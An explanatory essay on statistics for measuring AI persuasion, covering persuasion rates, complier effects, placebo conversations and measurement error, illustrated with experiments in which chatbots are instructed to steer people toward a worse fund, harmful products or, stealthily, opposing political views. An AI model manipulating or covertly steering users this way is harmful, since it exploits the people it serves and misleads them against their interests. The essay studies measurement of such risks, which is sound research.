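Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, introduced the formula to medicine in 1958. *Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) explains her argument using the example of smoking. If smoking never saves a life, the relative fall in the number of survivors equals the share of people killed by smoking among those who would otherwise have lived. The relative rise in deaths does not measure the share of any group killed by smoking. The same reasoning applies to the funds. Good choices fell from 63.7% to 34.4%, a relative drop of 46%. If the chatbot never turned a bad choice into a good one, it misled 46% of the people who would otherwise have chosen well. Mistakes rose by 81%, but that figure is not the share of any group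 that the chatbot misled.

For treatments that prevent harm, Sheps recommended the opposite. A polio vaccine acts on people who would otherwise get polio, so the natural measure is the relative fall in cases. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) discusses measures that divide p1 − p0 by 1 − p0 if the outcome becomes more common and by p0 if it becomes less common.

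Switching the denominator is useful when an AI does worse than its control arm. In Google DeepMind's health experiments with non-explicit steering, 50% of people strengthened their belief after talking to the model, compared with 57.7% after reading the cards. The persuasion formula gives −18%, which can't be read as a share of any group. Dividing by p0, the control arm's 57.7%, gives −13%. This means that at least 13% of the people who would have strengthened their belief after reading the cards would not have done so after talking to the model.

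In psychology the formula belongs to a theory of how people infer causes. Cheng (1997), in *From Covariation to Causation*, defines a cause's power as the probability that it produces the effect when it is present. Suppose that other influences lead a share p0 of people to make a mistake, and that the AI has probability q of producing the mistake in anyone, whatever the other influences do. People then make the mistake if either the AI or something else produces it:

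p1 = p0 + q − p0 × q

Solving for q gives (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0). Glymour (2013), in *Psychological and Normative Theories of Causal Power and the Probabilities of Causes*, identifies this structure as a "noisy or" gate, a standard component of probability networks. Each cause in such a gate can produce the effect independently.

Cheng's theory assumes more than Jun and Lee's definition does. The persuasion rate describes only people who would have chosen well without the AI. Causal power also covers people who would have erred anyway, and assumes they are equally susceptible to the AI. That could easily be wrong, since someone who is careless about fees may also be careless about advice. The difference matters little within one experiment, but more when researchers apply a result to people with a different baseline.

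Psychologists also disagree about whether ordinary causal judgments follow the formula. *From Covariation to Causation* (Buehner, Cheng and Clifford, 2003) reports that most researchers accept causal power as a standard for how people should reason, while Lober and Shanks, among others, doubt that people do reason that way.

Computer scientists reached the formula through the probability of sufficiency, which Judea Pearl defined as a counterpart to the probability of necessity. This is the probability that someone who neither met the AI nor made the target choice would have made that choice if they had met the AI. In a randomized experiment, these people are a representative sample of everyone who would not make the target choice without the AI, so the probability of sufficiency equals the persuasion rate. Tian and Pearl note that the resulting formula is the same as Sheps's and Cheng's.

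Without random assignment, the probability of sufficiency and the persuasion rate can differ, because people who seek out a chatbot may be easier to persuade than people who avoid it. Jun and Lee therefore distinguish the persuasion rate among people who received a message from Pearl's probability of sufficiency, which describes people who did not receive one.

### Baselines close to 100%

Cheng illustrates where the formula fails with a story about an allergy test. A doctor scratched a patient's back in many places and put a different food on each scratch. Hives broke out at every spot, which seemed to show that she was allergic to every food. But she was allergic to scratching, and hives appeared even where there was no food. The test could not show which foods caused hives, because the scratches alone would have caused them at every spot.

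p0 and p1 were both 100%, so the formula gives a persuasion rate of 0/0. An AI experiment has the same problem if everyone in the control arm makes the target choice. The risk difference is then zero, and a reader might conclude that the AI is harmless, even though the experiment included no one it could have persuaded.

The persuasion rate can be calculated when the baseline is just below 100%, but it is unreliable because a small error in p1 can change it greatly. If 98% of people make the target choice unaided and 99% make it with the AI, the persuasion rate is 50%. Raising p1 by one percentage point would make the rate 100%, and lowering it by one point would make the rate zero. In the fund experiment, 87.7% of larger investors chose the better fund without advice, and 95.0% chose it when the chatbot promoted it. The persuasion rate is 59%, but an error of one percentage point in the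 95.0% figure would change it by 8 points. The same error would change the rate by less than 2 points for the chatbot that promoted the worse fund to all investors. Jun and Lee also warn that their standard estimation methods may perform poorly when 1 − p0 is close to zero.

The forward rate does not have this problem when the baseline is near zero, and is then almost the same as the risk difference. But a baseline near zero makes protective effects hard to detect. Cheng describes a headache drug that seems useless because nobody in the trial had a headache, with or without it. An honest chatbot would also look useless in an experiment where people make no mistakes on their own.

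### More than two options

Many real choices include doing nothing. A customer whom a chatbot steers towards a bad fund might otherwise have bought a better one, or might have bought no fund at all. Jun and Lee call doing nothing the outside option, and suggest leaving people who would have taken it out of the denominator. The persuasion rate then describes people who would have bought a fund, but not the target. If o0 is the share of the control arm that takes the outside option, the formula becomes

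(p1 − p0) / (1 − p0 − o0)

Jun and Lee apply this idea to an experiment that gave some people a free subscription to *The Washington Post*. Among 701 people who answered a later survey, 34.6% of those with the offer and 29.6% of the others reported voting for the Democratic candidate for governor in 2005. The persuasion rate is at least 7.1% if everyone who did not vote Democratic counts as open to persuasion. It is at least 9.8% after an adjustment for people who would not have voted at all. (Both figures are minimums partly because some people with a subscription did not read the paper.)

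This adjustment can overstate persuasion, because it gives the right share only if the AI moves nobody straight from the outside option to the target. Suppose that without a chatbot, 40 of 100 customers buy nothing, 20 buy the worse fund and 40 buy the better one. With the chatbot, 36 buy the worse fund. The ordinary persuasion rate is 16/80, or 20%, and the adjusted rate is 16/40, or 40%. But if 6 of the 16 extra buyers would otherwise have bought nothing, the chatbot persuaded only 10 of the 40 people who would have bought the better fund, or 25%. The adjusted rate is too high because it includes those 6 in its numerator but not in its denominator.

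Researchers can look for this problem by comparing how many people take the outside option in each arm. In the example, the number who buy nothing would fall from 40 to 34 if the chatbot changed nobody else's decision to buy. This fall is worth reporting in itself, because a chatbot that talks people into a bad purchase harms them whether or not they were planning to buy something. The ordinary persuasion rate includes people who were not planning to buy anything in both the numerator and the denominator, so it is the safer choice when the outside option is also the better one, as with a scam.

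When a choice includes several harmful options, researchers also have to decide which ones count as the target. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, the AI promoted one of three harmful products. If only that product is the target, the persuasion rate includes people whom the AI moved to it from another harmful product. If any harmful product is the target, these people count as having already made the target choice. The first definition is better for measuring the AI's influence, and the second is better for measuring harm. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) extends the bounds on necessity and sufficiency to outcomes with more than two values, so researchers can also keep the options separate.

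### Opinions on a scale

The persuasion rate counts people who switch from one choice to another, so it does not apply directly to opinions measured on a scale from 0 to 100. If someone moves from 62 to 68, it is unclear whether the AI has persuaded them. Researchers have to choose a cut-off first, and the result can depend heavily on where they set it.

Suppose ten people would rate a policy at 10, 20, 30, 40, 45, 55, 60, 70, 80 and 90 without talking to an AI, and talking to it raises every rating by 10 points.

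| Rating that counts as support | Supporters without the AI | Supporters with the AI | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or more | 7 | 8 | 1/3 (33%) |
| 50 or more | 5 | 7 | 2/5 (40%) |
| 80 or more | 2 | 3 | 1/8 (13%) |

The AI had the same effect on everyone, but the persuasion rate ranges from 13% to 40%. The rate depends on how many people start just below the cut-off and how many start below it in total. Researchers could pick the cut-off that makes an AI look most or least persuasive, so they should choose it before they see the data. A cut-off is easiest to defend when it matches a real decision, such as the rating above which people sign a petition.

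Putting average ratings into the formula avoids the cut-off, but the result is no longer a share of people. In the example, the average rating rises from 50 to 60, so the formula gives (60 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 20%. The average rating covered 20% of the remaining distance to the top of the scale. All ten people moved, and none went all the way from opposition to full support.

Some experiments, such as the policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, report average ratings. To calculate a persuasion rate from them, readers would need the share of people in each arm whose ratings were above a stated cut-off.

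## Effects on people who actually met the AI

Some people assigned to a manipulating chatbot ignore it, leave after a message or two, or use it for weeks without raising the subject it is instructed to push. People are exposed only if they have a conversation about that subject or receive the message. When only some of the people assigned to an AI are exposed, the effect of offering the AI can differ greatly from the effect of being exposed to it.

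Most experiments avoid the problem by paying people to have the conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion examines attitude change under "enforced exposure". Greubel and colleagues required at least one message from each participant, Akbulut and colleagues five, and Sabour and colleagues ten turns. Jun and Lee call a study in which everyone's exposure matches their assignment a "sharp persuasion design". In such a study, p1 − p0 is both the effect of being assigned to the AI and the effect of talking to it. If the model refuses to manipulate, however, participants can still talk to it without being manipulated.

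Outside experiments, people can ignore the AI. In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that use campaign-approved material, can hold thousands of conversations a day and in some cases are meant to change voters' minds. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 of every 10,000 people targeted. Rand, who worked on two experiments on chatbots and voters, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that chatbots can persuade only the people who engage with them.

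### Why users differ from non-users

Suppose a bank offers a randomly chosen half of its customers a chatbot that promotes the worse of two funds. The other half have no access to it and choose without advice. These are invented results for 100 customers in each arm:

| Group | Customers | Chose the worse fund | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm (no chatbot) | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Offered the chatbot | 100 | 40 | 40% |
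| – of whom used it | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| – of whom ignored it | 60 | 12 | 20% |

Comparing customers who used the chatbot with those who ignored it suggests an effect of 50 percentage points, and comparing users with the control arm suggests 40. Both figures are too high because customers chose whether to use the chatbot. Random assignment made only the two full arms comparable, so users may have differed from both comparison groups before they met the chatbot.

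The table shows a sign of the bias. Neither the control arm nor the 60 non-users talked to the chatbot, yet 30% of the control arm chose the worse fund, compared with 20% of the non-users. If the offer alone changed nothing, the non-users must already have been more careful than the average customer. The users must then have been less careful, and many of them would have chosen the worse fund anyway.

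Comparing users with non-users can also make the chatbot look less harmful than it is, if the most careful customers were the ones who asked for advice. Adjusting for age, education or financial knowledge helps only as far as these factors explain who uses the chatbot, and researchers can't confirm that they have recorded every relevant factor.

Regrouping people by what they received also makes the groups less comparable. This happened in the study where people were moved to the AI group when no human partner turned up. Leaving them in the human group would have kept the groups comparable, but many people in that group would then have talked to an AI.

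### Intention-to-treat and complier effects

The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned to the AI, whether or not people were then exposed to it. In the bank example, it is 40% − 30%, or 10 percentage points. Random assignment is enough to justify this estimate if researchers know everyone's final choice.

A bank or a regulator needs this figure to predict how many more customers will choose the worse fund if the bank offers the chatbot. The figure depends partly on uptake, so a more prominent button could raise it without any change in what the chatbot writes. Political campaigns likewise have to include the cost of finding people willing to talk to the AI, though the conversation itself may cost almost nothing. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, reports an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to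 $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods, once the price of reaching people is included.

To estimate how risky the chatbot is for customers who use it, researchers need the complier average effect, because the intention-to-treat effect doesn't show this. The complier average effect is the average effect of exposure among compliers, the people who talk to the AI if assigned to it and not otherwise. "Complier" refers only to following the assignment, so a complier may reject everything the chatbot recommends.

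The estimate rests on three assumptions:

- Chance decides who is assigned to the AI.
- Assignment affects people's choices only through exposure. Economists call this the exclusion restriction.
- Nobody does the opposite of their assignment, using the AI only if assigned to go without it. Economists call such people defiers.

With chatbots, the exclusion restriction is the hardest of these to defend. An offer of AI advice might make customers suspicious of the bank, or prompt them to look harder at the fees, even if they never open the chat. A campaign's text reminds people of the election whether or not they reply. Customers may also repeat the chatbot's advice to friends in the control arm, which exposes people whom the researchers count as unexposed. Defiers are a smaller worry, and they can't exist if the control arm has no access to the AI. If it does, a defier would be someone who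 looks for the chatbot on her own but refuses it when the bank encourages her to use it.

Under these assumptions, the 60 customers who ignored the chatbot would have made the same choices without the offer. The whole difference between the arms therefore comes from the 40 who used it. Ten extra bad choices among 40 people is an effect of 25 percentage points. The general formula is

complier effect = (yT − yC) / (eT − eC)

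Here yT and yC are the shares of people who make the target choice in the AI arm and the control arm, and eT and eC are the shares exposed to the AI. If some people in the control arm find the AI anyway, subtracting eC removes the people who would have used it in either arm.

Dividing by the difference in exposure also magnifies errors. If the offer alone raised the share choosing the worse fund by one percentage point, the complier effect in the bank example would be 2.5 points too high. With the campaign's 1.7% response rate, a one-point effect of the text message itself would distort the estimate by 59 points. When few people respond, the complier effect is only as believable as the claim that the invitation itself did not affect choices.

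### The Fox News formula

DellaVigna and Kaplan had to deal with incomplete exposure in their 2007 study of Fox News. They compared American towns where the local cable service carried the channel by the 2000 election with towns where it did not. Comparing viewers with non-viewers would not have isolated its effect, because Republicans are more likely to watch a Republican-leaning channel. DellaVigna and Kaplan argued that the channel's availability was close to random once they accounted for other differences between the towns. They took votes from town election results and used separate audience data to estimate how many more people watched where cable carried the channel.

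They found that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns with Fox News. To turn this into a persuasion rate, they used the formula

f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

The first part is the complier effect. The second part is meant to leave out people who needed no persuading. In it, y0 is the share who would vote Republican if nobody watched the channel. Researchers usually can't observe that share because some people in the control towns watch too, so DellaVigna and Kaplan used yC instead. They estimated that Fox News persuaded 3% to 28% of its viewers, depending on how they measured the audience.

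In the bank example, nobody in the control arm used the chatbot, so y0 is exactly 30%. The formula gives 25/0.70, or 35.7%.

Other researchers widely adopted the measure, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow used it in a 2010 survey to compare persuasion across many studies. Jun and Lee show that f is generally not the persuasion rate of any group of people, because its two parts describe different groups. The 25 points are the effect among compliers, but the 70% is the share of all customers who would choose well without the AI. f equals the compliers' persuasion rate only if compliers would make the target choice as often as everyone else without the AI. The bank's users would make it more often, because they are less careful than the average customer.

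### The persuasion rate among compliers

Jun and Lee propose the local persuasion rate, which is the persuasion rate among compliers. To calculate it, researchers need to know how compliers would have chosen without the AI, which they can work out by subtraction.

In the control arm, 30 of 100 customers chose the worse fund. About 60 of the 100 would have ignored the chatbot if the bank had offered it, and 12 of those 60 chose the worse fund, judging by the 60 who ignored it in the other arm. The other 18 bad choices must have come from the 40 customers who would have used the chatbot, which leaves 22 who chose well without it. In the arm offered the chatbot, 28 of the 40 users chose the worse fund. If the chatbot steered nobody away from the worse fund, it misled 10 of the 22 users who would have chosen well without it, or 45.5%.

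Jun and Lee's formula gives the same result using the number of people who were not exposed and did not make the target choice. There are 70 of them in the control arm and 48 in the AI arm. The difference, 22, is the number of compliers who would not have made the target choice without exposure, and 10/22 is 45.5%.

One experiment has now produced five figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
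|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat effect | 40 − 30 | 10 points | How much does offering the chatbot raise the share of customers who choose the worse fund? |
| Persuasion rate by assignment | 10/70 | 14.3% | Of all customers who would choose well without the offer, what share choose badly because of it? |
| Complier effect | 10/0.40 | 25 points | How much does the chatbot raise the share who choose the worse fund among the people who use it? |
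| f | 25/0.70 | 35.7% | None, unless users and non-users would err equally often unaided |
| Compliers' persuasion rate | 10/22 | 45.5% | Of the users who would choose well alone, what share does the chatbot mislead? |

The two persuasion rates that have a clear meaning also require assuming that the chatbot turns nobody away from the target. The intention-to-treat and complier effects do not require this assumption because they measure net changes.

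Here f is too low, because users would, unaided, make more mistakes than the average customer. It is too high when compliers would make the target choice less often than average, and can then exceed 100%. This happens in the experiment with free subscriptions to *The Washington Post*, where the offer raised the Democratic vote by 5.0 points. Jun and Lee count people as exposed if they read a newspaper at least several times a week. By that definition, 56.3% of people who got the offer were exposed, compared with 49.9% of the others, a difference of 6.4 points.

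Dividing the 5.0-point effect by this 6.4-point difference gives a complier effect of 78 points. f divides that effect by the 70% of the whole control group who did not vote Democratic. The result is 110%, which is impossible because a persuasion rate cannot exceed 100%. The local persuasion rate instead divides by the share of compliers who would not have voted Democratic without reading a paper. The data imply that this share is about 96%, which gives a local rate of 81%. This estimate is very uncertain, with an 80% confidence interval from 12% to 100%, because the subscriptions turned so few people into regular readers.

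Jun and Lee also recalculate several results from the 2010 survey on voter turnout. In one experiment with phone calls, turnout was 71.1% among people assigned to receive a call and 66.0% among the others. The survey's persuasion rate, f, is 20.4%, but the data are consistent with a rate as low as 15.0%. In another experiment, f is 4.5%, and the rate could be as low as 2.7% among compliers and 1.8% among everyone. Jun and Lee take these minimums as a sign that the effects may be smaller than the survey suggests. That is possible, but a minimum below f doesn't show that f is too high. In the bank example, f is also above the 14.3% minimum for everyone, yet it understates the rate among compliers.

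To calculate the local persuasion rate, researchers need to know both whether each person was exposed and what that person chose. DellaVigna and Kaplan could not link the two, because their data on votes and audiences came from separate sources. If the bank knew only that 40% of customers used the chatbot and that 40% chose the worse fund, it could still calculate the complier effect. But it would not know how many of the bad choices came from non-users, so the compliers' persuasion rate could be anything from 25% to 100%. Chatbot companies rarely have this problem, because their logs record who talked to the chatbot, and an experimenter can match the logs to people's choices.

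Even with perfect logs, compliers may differ from the people who stayed away. If the bank made the chatbot compulsory, the 60 customers who ignored it would have to use it too. If it influenced none of them, the persuasion rate for all customers would be 14.3%. If it misled all 48 of them who now choose well, it would mislead 58 of the 70 customers who would choose well alone, or 83%. The experiment provides no basis for preferring any figure within that range, because the 60 customers never used the chatbot.

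### Placebo conversations

Researchers can observe the compliers' baseline directly by giving the control arm a placebo conversation. People in both arms receive the same invitation to chat with an AI. Once they start, the AI promotes its target in one arm and discusses an unrelated subject in the other. Everyone has the same experience until then, so the people who start chatting should be similar in both arms. Researchers can therefore compare these two groups fairly, which they couldn't do with users and non-users.

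Political scientists have used this design to study door-to-door canvassing, where many people never open the door. In a 2016 experiment on reducing transphobia, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla had canvassers talk to the comparison group about recycling.

In the bank example, about 40 of 100 customers in a placebo arm would start chatting, and 18 of those 40 (45%) would choose the worse fund. The bank would observe this baseline directly instead of calculating it by subtraction, and could compare it with the 70% of manipulative chatbot users who chose the worse fund.

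A placebo is most useful when few people respond. Suppose a campaign texts 10,000 people in each arm, 170 in each arm reply, and 30% of all voters would make the target choice anyway. If the conversation raises the share among those who reply from 45% to 70%, the intention-to-treat effect is only 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.3. The campaign could easily conclude that its chatbot has no effect. Comparing the 170 who replied in each arm would show a difference of 25 points, with a margin of about 10. The 9,830 people in each arm who never replied add only chance variation to the intention-to-treat comparison.

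The design works only if researchers count someone as engaged before the two conversations diverge. If they count only people who finish, they will exclude those who quit the manipulation arm because the chatbot was pushy, but keep similar people in the placebo arm. The placebo chat's topic also must not affect the choice. A chat about household budgets, for example, could make customers more careful with the funds.

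Only some placebos let researchers compare people who talked to a persuasive AI with control participants who would also have talked to it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which the AI tried to strengthen people's political views, tried to weaken them or had a non-political conversation. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days but showed no sign of increasing it. All participants were asked to chat, so researchers could compare those who started chatting in each group. In an experiment with 5,150 people described in PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, some participants talked to a chatbot that argued for a pro-immigration policy, while the placebo group watched a video unrelated to immigration. A video works as a control if everyone completes their task, but if some people refuse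 to chat, researchers can't tell which video watchers would have refused too.

### Eight weeks with a stealthy chatbot

Kalla has since tested what an AI achieves when it has to wait for an opening. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three arms in an eight-week field experiment:

- A custom-built chatbot stealthily argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
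- An unmodified chatbot served as the control.
- An unmodified chatbot came first, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

The stealthy chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks. A standard deviation measures how widely opinions differ from person to person. The single overt conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

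The figure for the stealthy chatbot is an intention-to-treat effect, meaning that it averages over everyone who had the modified chatbot, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. The figure for the overt conversation describes people who discussed the policy because the researchers arranged it. The gap could therefore arise because the policy seldom came up with the stealthy chatbot, because the chatbot's arguments were weak when it did, or both.

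The share of people who raised the topic would decide between these explanations, and neither effect reveals it. Dividing the 0.034 by a range of possible shares shows how much depends on it:

| Share of people who raised the topic | Implied effect on each of them (standard deviations) | As a share of the overt effect |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 | 9% |
| 50% | 0.068 | 19% |
| 20% | 0.17 | 47% |
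| 9.4% | 0.36 | 100% |

If only about one person in eleven raised the policy, low exposure could explain the entire gap, and a stealthy conversation would be as powerful as an overt one. If nearly everyone raised it, stealthy persuasion was weak even when it happened. Low exposure probably explains much of the gap, because few people are likely to bring up one particular economic policy with a chatbot, but this is a guess about how people use chatbots rather than a finding of the experiment.

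The two treatments also differ in other ways. A chatbot that hides its aim can't argue as directly or for as long as one that argues openly. The overt conversation came after the eight weeks, so people probably had less time to drift back to their old opinions.

Chance also makes the stealth effect uncertain. If the three arms were about equal in size, its margin of error is 0.09 standard deviations by a rough calculation, although adjusting for people's initial opinions would reduce it. Without that adjustment, the true effect could be zero or about a third of the overt one.

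The control arm lets researchers separate how often people were exposed from the effect of each exposure. Some people with the unmodified chatbot must also have raised the policy, and they can serve as a placebo group for those who raised it with the stealthy chatbot. Researchers would have to select people by their first mention of the topic, because a chatbot that argues back may prompt more discussion later. A fourth arm, in which people had one arranged conversation about the policy with the stealthy chatbot, would show how much concealment weakens the argument.

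Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk AI poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into overt persuasion. One such study, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), found that AI models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. That finding can be accurate for people who have the conversation but still poorly predict the effect on a population in which most people don't.

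The field result has limits as a forecast. An effect of 1 percentage point among 100 million users is a million people, which could matter in a close election. The chatbot could also try to influence people only when a particular subject came up, which may seldom happen. A chatbot that steered people towards certain products might have many more opportunities, because people often ask for advice before buying something.

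### How much contact counts as exposure

A customer may open a chatbot and close it again, read one reply, or argue with it for an hour. Researchers have to decide where exposure begins, and the complier effect depends on their decision. Suppose that 40 of the bank's 100 customers opened the chatbot, 25 sent at least three messages and 10 finished the conversation:

| Counted as exposed | Share of customers | Complier effect (points) |
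|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot | 40% | 25 |
| Sent at least three messages | 25% | 40 |
| Finished the conversation | 10% | 100 |

The chatbot caused 10 extra bad choices in every row. The last row would mean everyone who finished the conversation chose badly and would have chosen well without it, which is hard to believe. The strict definition breaks the exclusion restriction because it counts people who left early as unexposed, even though the chatbot may have influenced them, and attributes their bad choices to the people who stayed.

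A loose definition of exposure is safer. If "exposed" includes everyone the chatbot could have influenced, the complier effect is a sound average for those people, although it combines those who glanced at the screen with those who argued with the chatbot for an hour. DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimates of the share of viewers Fox News persuaded range from 3% to 28% because they depend on who counts as a viewer. Dividing the same gain in votes by a smaller audience gives a higher persuasion rate, and researchers can reasonably disagree about how much Fox News a person has to watch to be counted.

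The newspaper experiment shows how a poor definition of exposure can mislead. Half of the people who weren't offered a free subscription to *The Washington Post* already read a newspaper several times a week. In the other group, the offer could have led similar people to read the *Post* instead of their usual paper. Jun and Lee's definition, which they chose to illustrate their methods, doesn't count such a switch as a change in exposure. Their calculation therefore attributes any effect of switching to the 6.4% who became regular readers, which may be one reason why the estimated persuasion rate is so high. DellaVigna and Gentzkow, who analysed the same experiment, counted people as exposed if they had accepted the free subscription. This is closer to measuring contact with the *Post*, but it includes people who never opened it.

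Researchers can measure the amount of exposure instead of choosing a threshold. If the bank's customers sent an average of two messages each, counting those who sent none, the intention-to-treat effect of 10 points is equivalent to 5 points per message. However, the first few messages may cause most of the effect. In the fund experiment, participants most commonly sent one message, and the chatbot that promoted the worse fund still raised mistakes by 29 points.

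Comparing long conversations with short ones doesn't solve this, because people choose when to stop. Someone who accepts the advice at once may leave after one message, while a sceptic keeps arguing. Long conversations would then look less persuasive than short ones, even if every extra message made people more likely to follow the advice. To measure the effect of a longer conversation, researchers can randomly assign its length, for instance by ending some chats after one reply and others after five.

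In studies of everyday use, the intention-to-treat effect is the safest main result because it needs no definition of exposure. If researchers also publish how many people received the offer, how many opened the chat, how many replied and how many reached the subject the AI was pushing, readers can calculate complier effects under more than one definition. Researchers who report a complier effect themselves should choose the exposure threshold before they see the results, because a stricter threshold almost always increases the estimated effect.

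## Measurement noise, dropout and precision

The calculations so far treat p0 and p1 as known, but researchers estimate them from recorded answers, some of which are wrong or missing. The estimates also vary by chance, even when the records are perfect.

### Misrecorded choices

Suppose an AI raises the share of people who make the target choice from 10% to 40%, but 5% of participants, at random, click the opposite of what they meant. If p is the true share in either arm, the recorded share is

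0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.90p

The study will therefore record 14% and 41%. The table also shows an AI that raises the share from 60% to 90%, which the study will record as 59% and 86%.

| Measure | True, 10% → 40% | Recorded | True, 60% → 90% | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference (points) | 30 | 27 | 30 | 27 |
| Risk ratio | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.50 | 1.46 |
| Odds ratio | 6.0 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
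| Persuasion rate | 33% | 31% | 75% | 66% |

Random misclicks shrink the difference in choice rates by a tenth, whatever the baseline. They distort the risk ratio most when the target choice is rare and the persuasion rate most when it is common. They can distort the odds ratio in both cases.

Odds ratios are especially unreliable when people rarely make mistakes unaided. If the true shares are 1% and 10%, the odds ratio is 11.0, but misclicks cut it to 2.6, because about five in six of the mistakes recorded in the control arm are misclicks. The difference between the shares falls only from 9 percentage points to 8.1. Chance can also change the odds ratio a lot. If 3 of 300 people make a mistake in the control arm and 30 of 300 do in the AI arm, the odds ratio is 11.0. One more mistake in the control arm would lower it to 8.2, and one fewer would raise it to 16.6.

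Errors often run in one direction. Victims of fraud may hide that they sent money, but few people would invent a loss. If one in five people who make the target choice conceals it in both arms, 10% and 40% become 8% and 32%. The risk ratio is still 4.0, which illustrates a result that *Identification of vaccine effects when exposure status is unknown* (2021) describes as well known in epidemiology. The difference falls from 30 points to 24, and the persuasion rate from 33% to 26%. The opposite error changes the risk ratio and the difference but not the persuasion rate. If a survey records 10% of good choices as bad in both arms, the shares become 19% and 46%, and the persuasion rate is 27/81, which is still 33%.

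Researchers can correct for errors if they know how common they are. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) covers studies in which a language model labels the outcomes. People label a sample of the same items, which shows the judge's sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects) and specificity (the share of other cases it correctly leaves out). The corrected share is

(recorded share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

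In the misclick example, this gives (0.41 − 0.05)/0.90, or 40%. The confidence interval also has to allow for error in the two rates.

Akbulut and colleagues used such a judge to find manipulative cues. It was right on 94.8% of clear examples but only 57.3% of difficult ones. The results on clear examples imply a sensitivity of about 94% and a specificity of about 95%. Correcting for these errors would lower the share of responses containing a cue from 30.3% to about 29% under explicit steering, and from 8.8% to about 5% under non-explicit steering. These corrections are only a rough illustration, because real conversations are probably harder to judge than clear examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying one correction to several AI models without checking that the judge errs equally often on each.

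### Guessing and inattention

If 10% of people pick at random between two options, half of them will choose the target, and true shares of 10% and 40% again become 14% and 41%. Guessing pulls every share towards 50%, so it inflates a low baseline error rate. With one good option and three harmful ones, as in the study by Sabour and colleagues, guessing pulls the share of harmful choices towards 75%.

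A guess is a real choice, unlike a misclick, which hides what someone chose. Someone who guesses wrong in the fund experiment ends up in the worse fund. Whether guesses belong in p0 depends on whether the same people would guess with their own savings. They would probably take more care over a pension, because the stakes in the experiment were small. If the index grew at its average rate, the wrong fund cost someone who invested 50 units per period about 3 pence, and someone who invested all 100 about 6 pence.

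But guessing can't explain all the mistakes. Among smaller investors without advice, 71.9% chose the worse fund, and guessing alone would have produced 50%, so many of them must have followed a misleading rule. Among larger investors, 12.3% chose the worse fund, so at most about a quarter were guessing.

Choosing the target at random, as Salvi and colleagues did in the bookshop experiment, protects the baseline from this problem, because careless readers then pick a sponsored book as often as careful readers who ignore the promotion. Of the 402 people who used the search engine, 90 (22%) chose a sponsored book, and chance could explain the difference from the expected fifth (p = 0.24). Careless readers in the chatbot groups still dilute the measured effect.

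### Participants who guess the study's purpose

Errors that are equally common in both arms can shrink an effect, but only errors that depend on the arm can create one. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) calls an error differential if the treatment affects the recorded outcome other than by changing the true outcome.

Heng and Shaw (2022) point out in *Sensitivity Analysis for Binary Outcome Misclassification in Randomization Tests via Integer Programming* that random assignment does not remove such errors. In their example, a trial of the drug finasteride, doctors diagnosed prostate cancer in 803 of 4,368 men who took it and 1,147 of 4,692 who took a placebo, yet they diagnosed more high-grade cancers in the finasteride group (280 against 237). Later researchers suggested that misdiagnosis might explain this puzzle, since a treatment can change how easily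 doctors detect a tumour.

In AI studies, the main worry is a demand effect, where participants work out what the researchers expect and act accordingly. After ten messages from a chatbot, people usually know which answer it favours, while people who received no advice don't. Suppose the chatbot persuades nobody, but 5% of those who would have given another answer give the favoured one out of politeness. If the baseline is 10%, the share giving the favoured answer rises to 14.5%, and the study reports an uplift of 4.5 points.

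If the AI had no real effect, the persuasion rate would be the share of people who played along out of politeness, among those who would otherwise have answered differently. For the chatbot that promoted the worse fund, that share would have to be 46%, which is hard to believe. For strengthened beliefs in Google DeepMind's experiments, it would be 18% on policy and 2% on health. The one-sided cards also hinted at a favoured answer, so some of the politeness should cancel out. Heng and Shaw propose a related check called "warning accuracy", the level of recording accuracy below which a study's conclusion could change.

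Researchers can make a study's purpose harder to guess, as Akbulut and colleagues did by telling participants in the finance and health experiments that they were testing a new platform. Researchers can also make participants lose money if they do what they think the study wants, although a few pence, as in the fund experiment, is a weak deterrent.

### Missing outcomes

If 10% of an arm drops out and 40% of the rest make the target choice, the share for the whole arm lies between 36% and 46%. The lower figure assumes none of the missing people would have made that choice, and the upper figure assumes all of them would have. Economists call these worst-case bounds. For a difference between two arms, the width of the range is the sum of the two missing shares.

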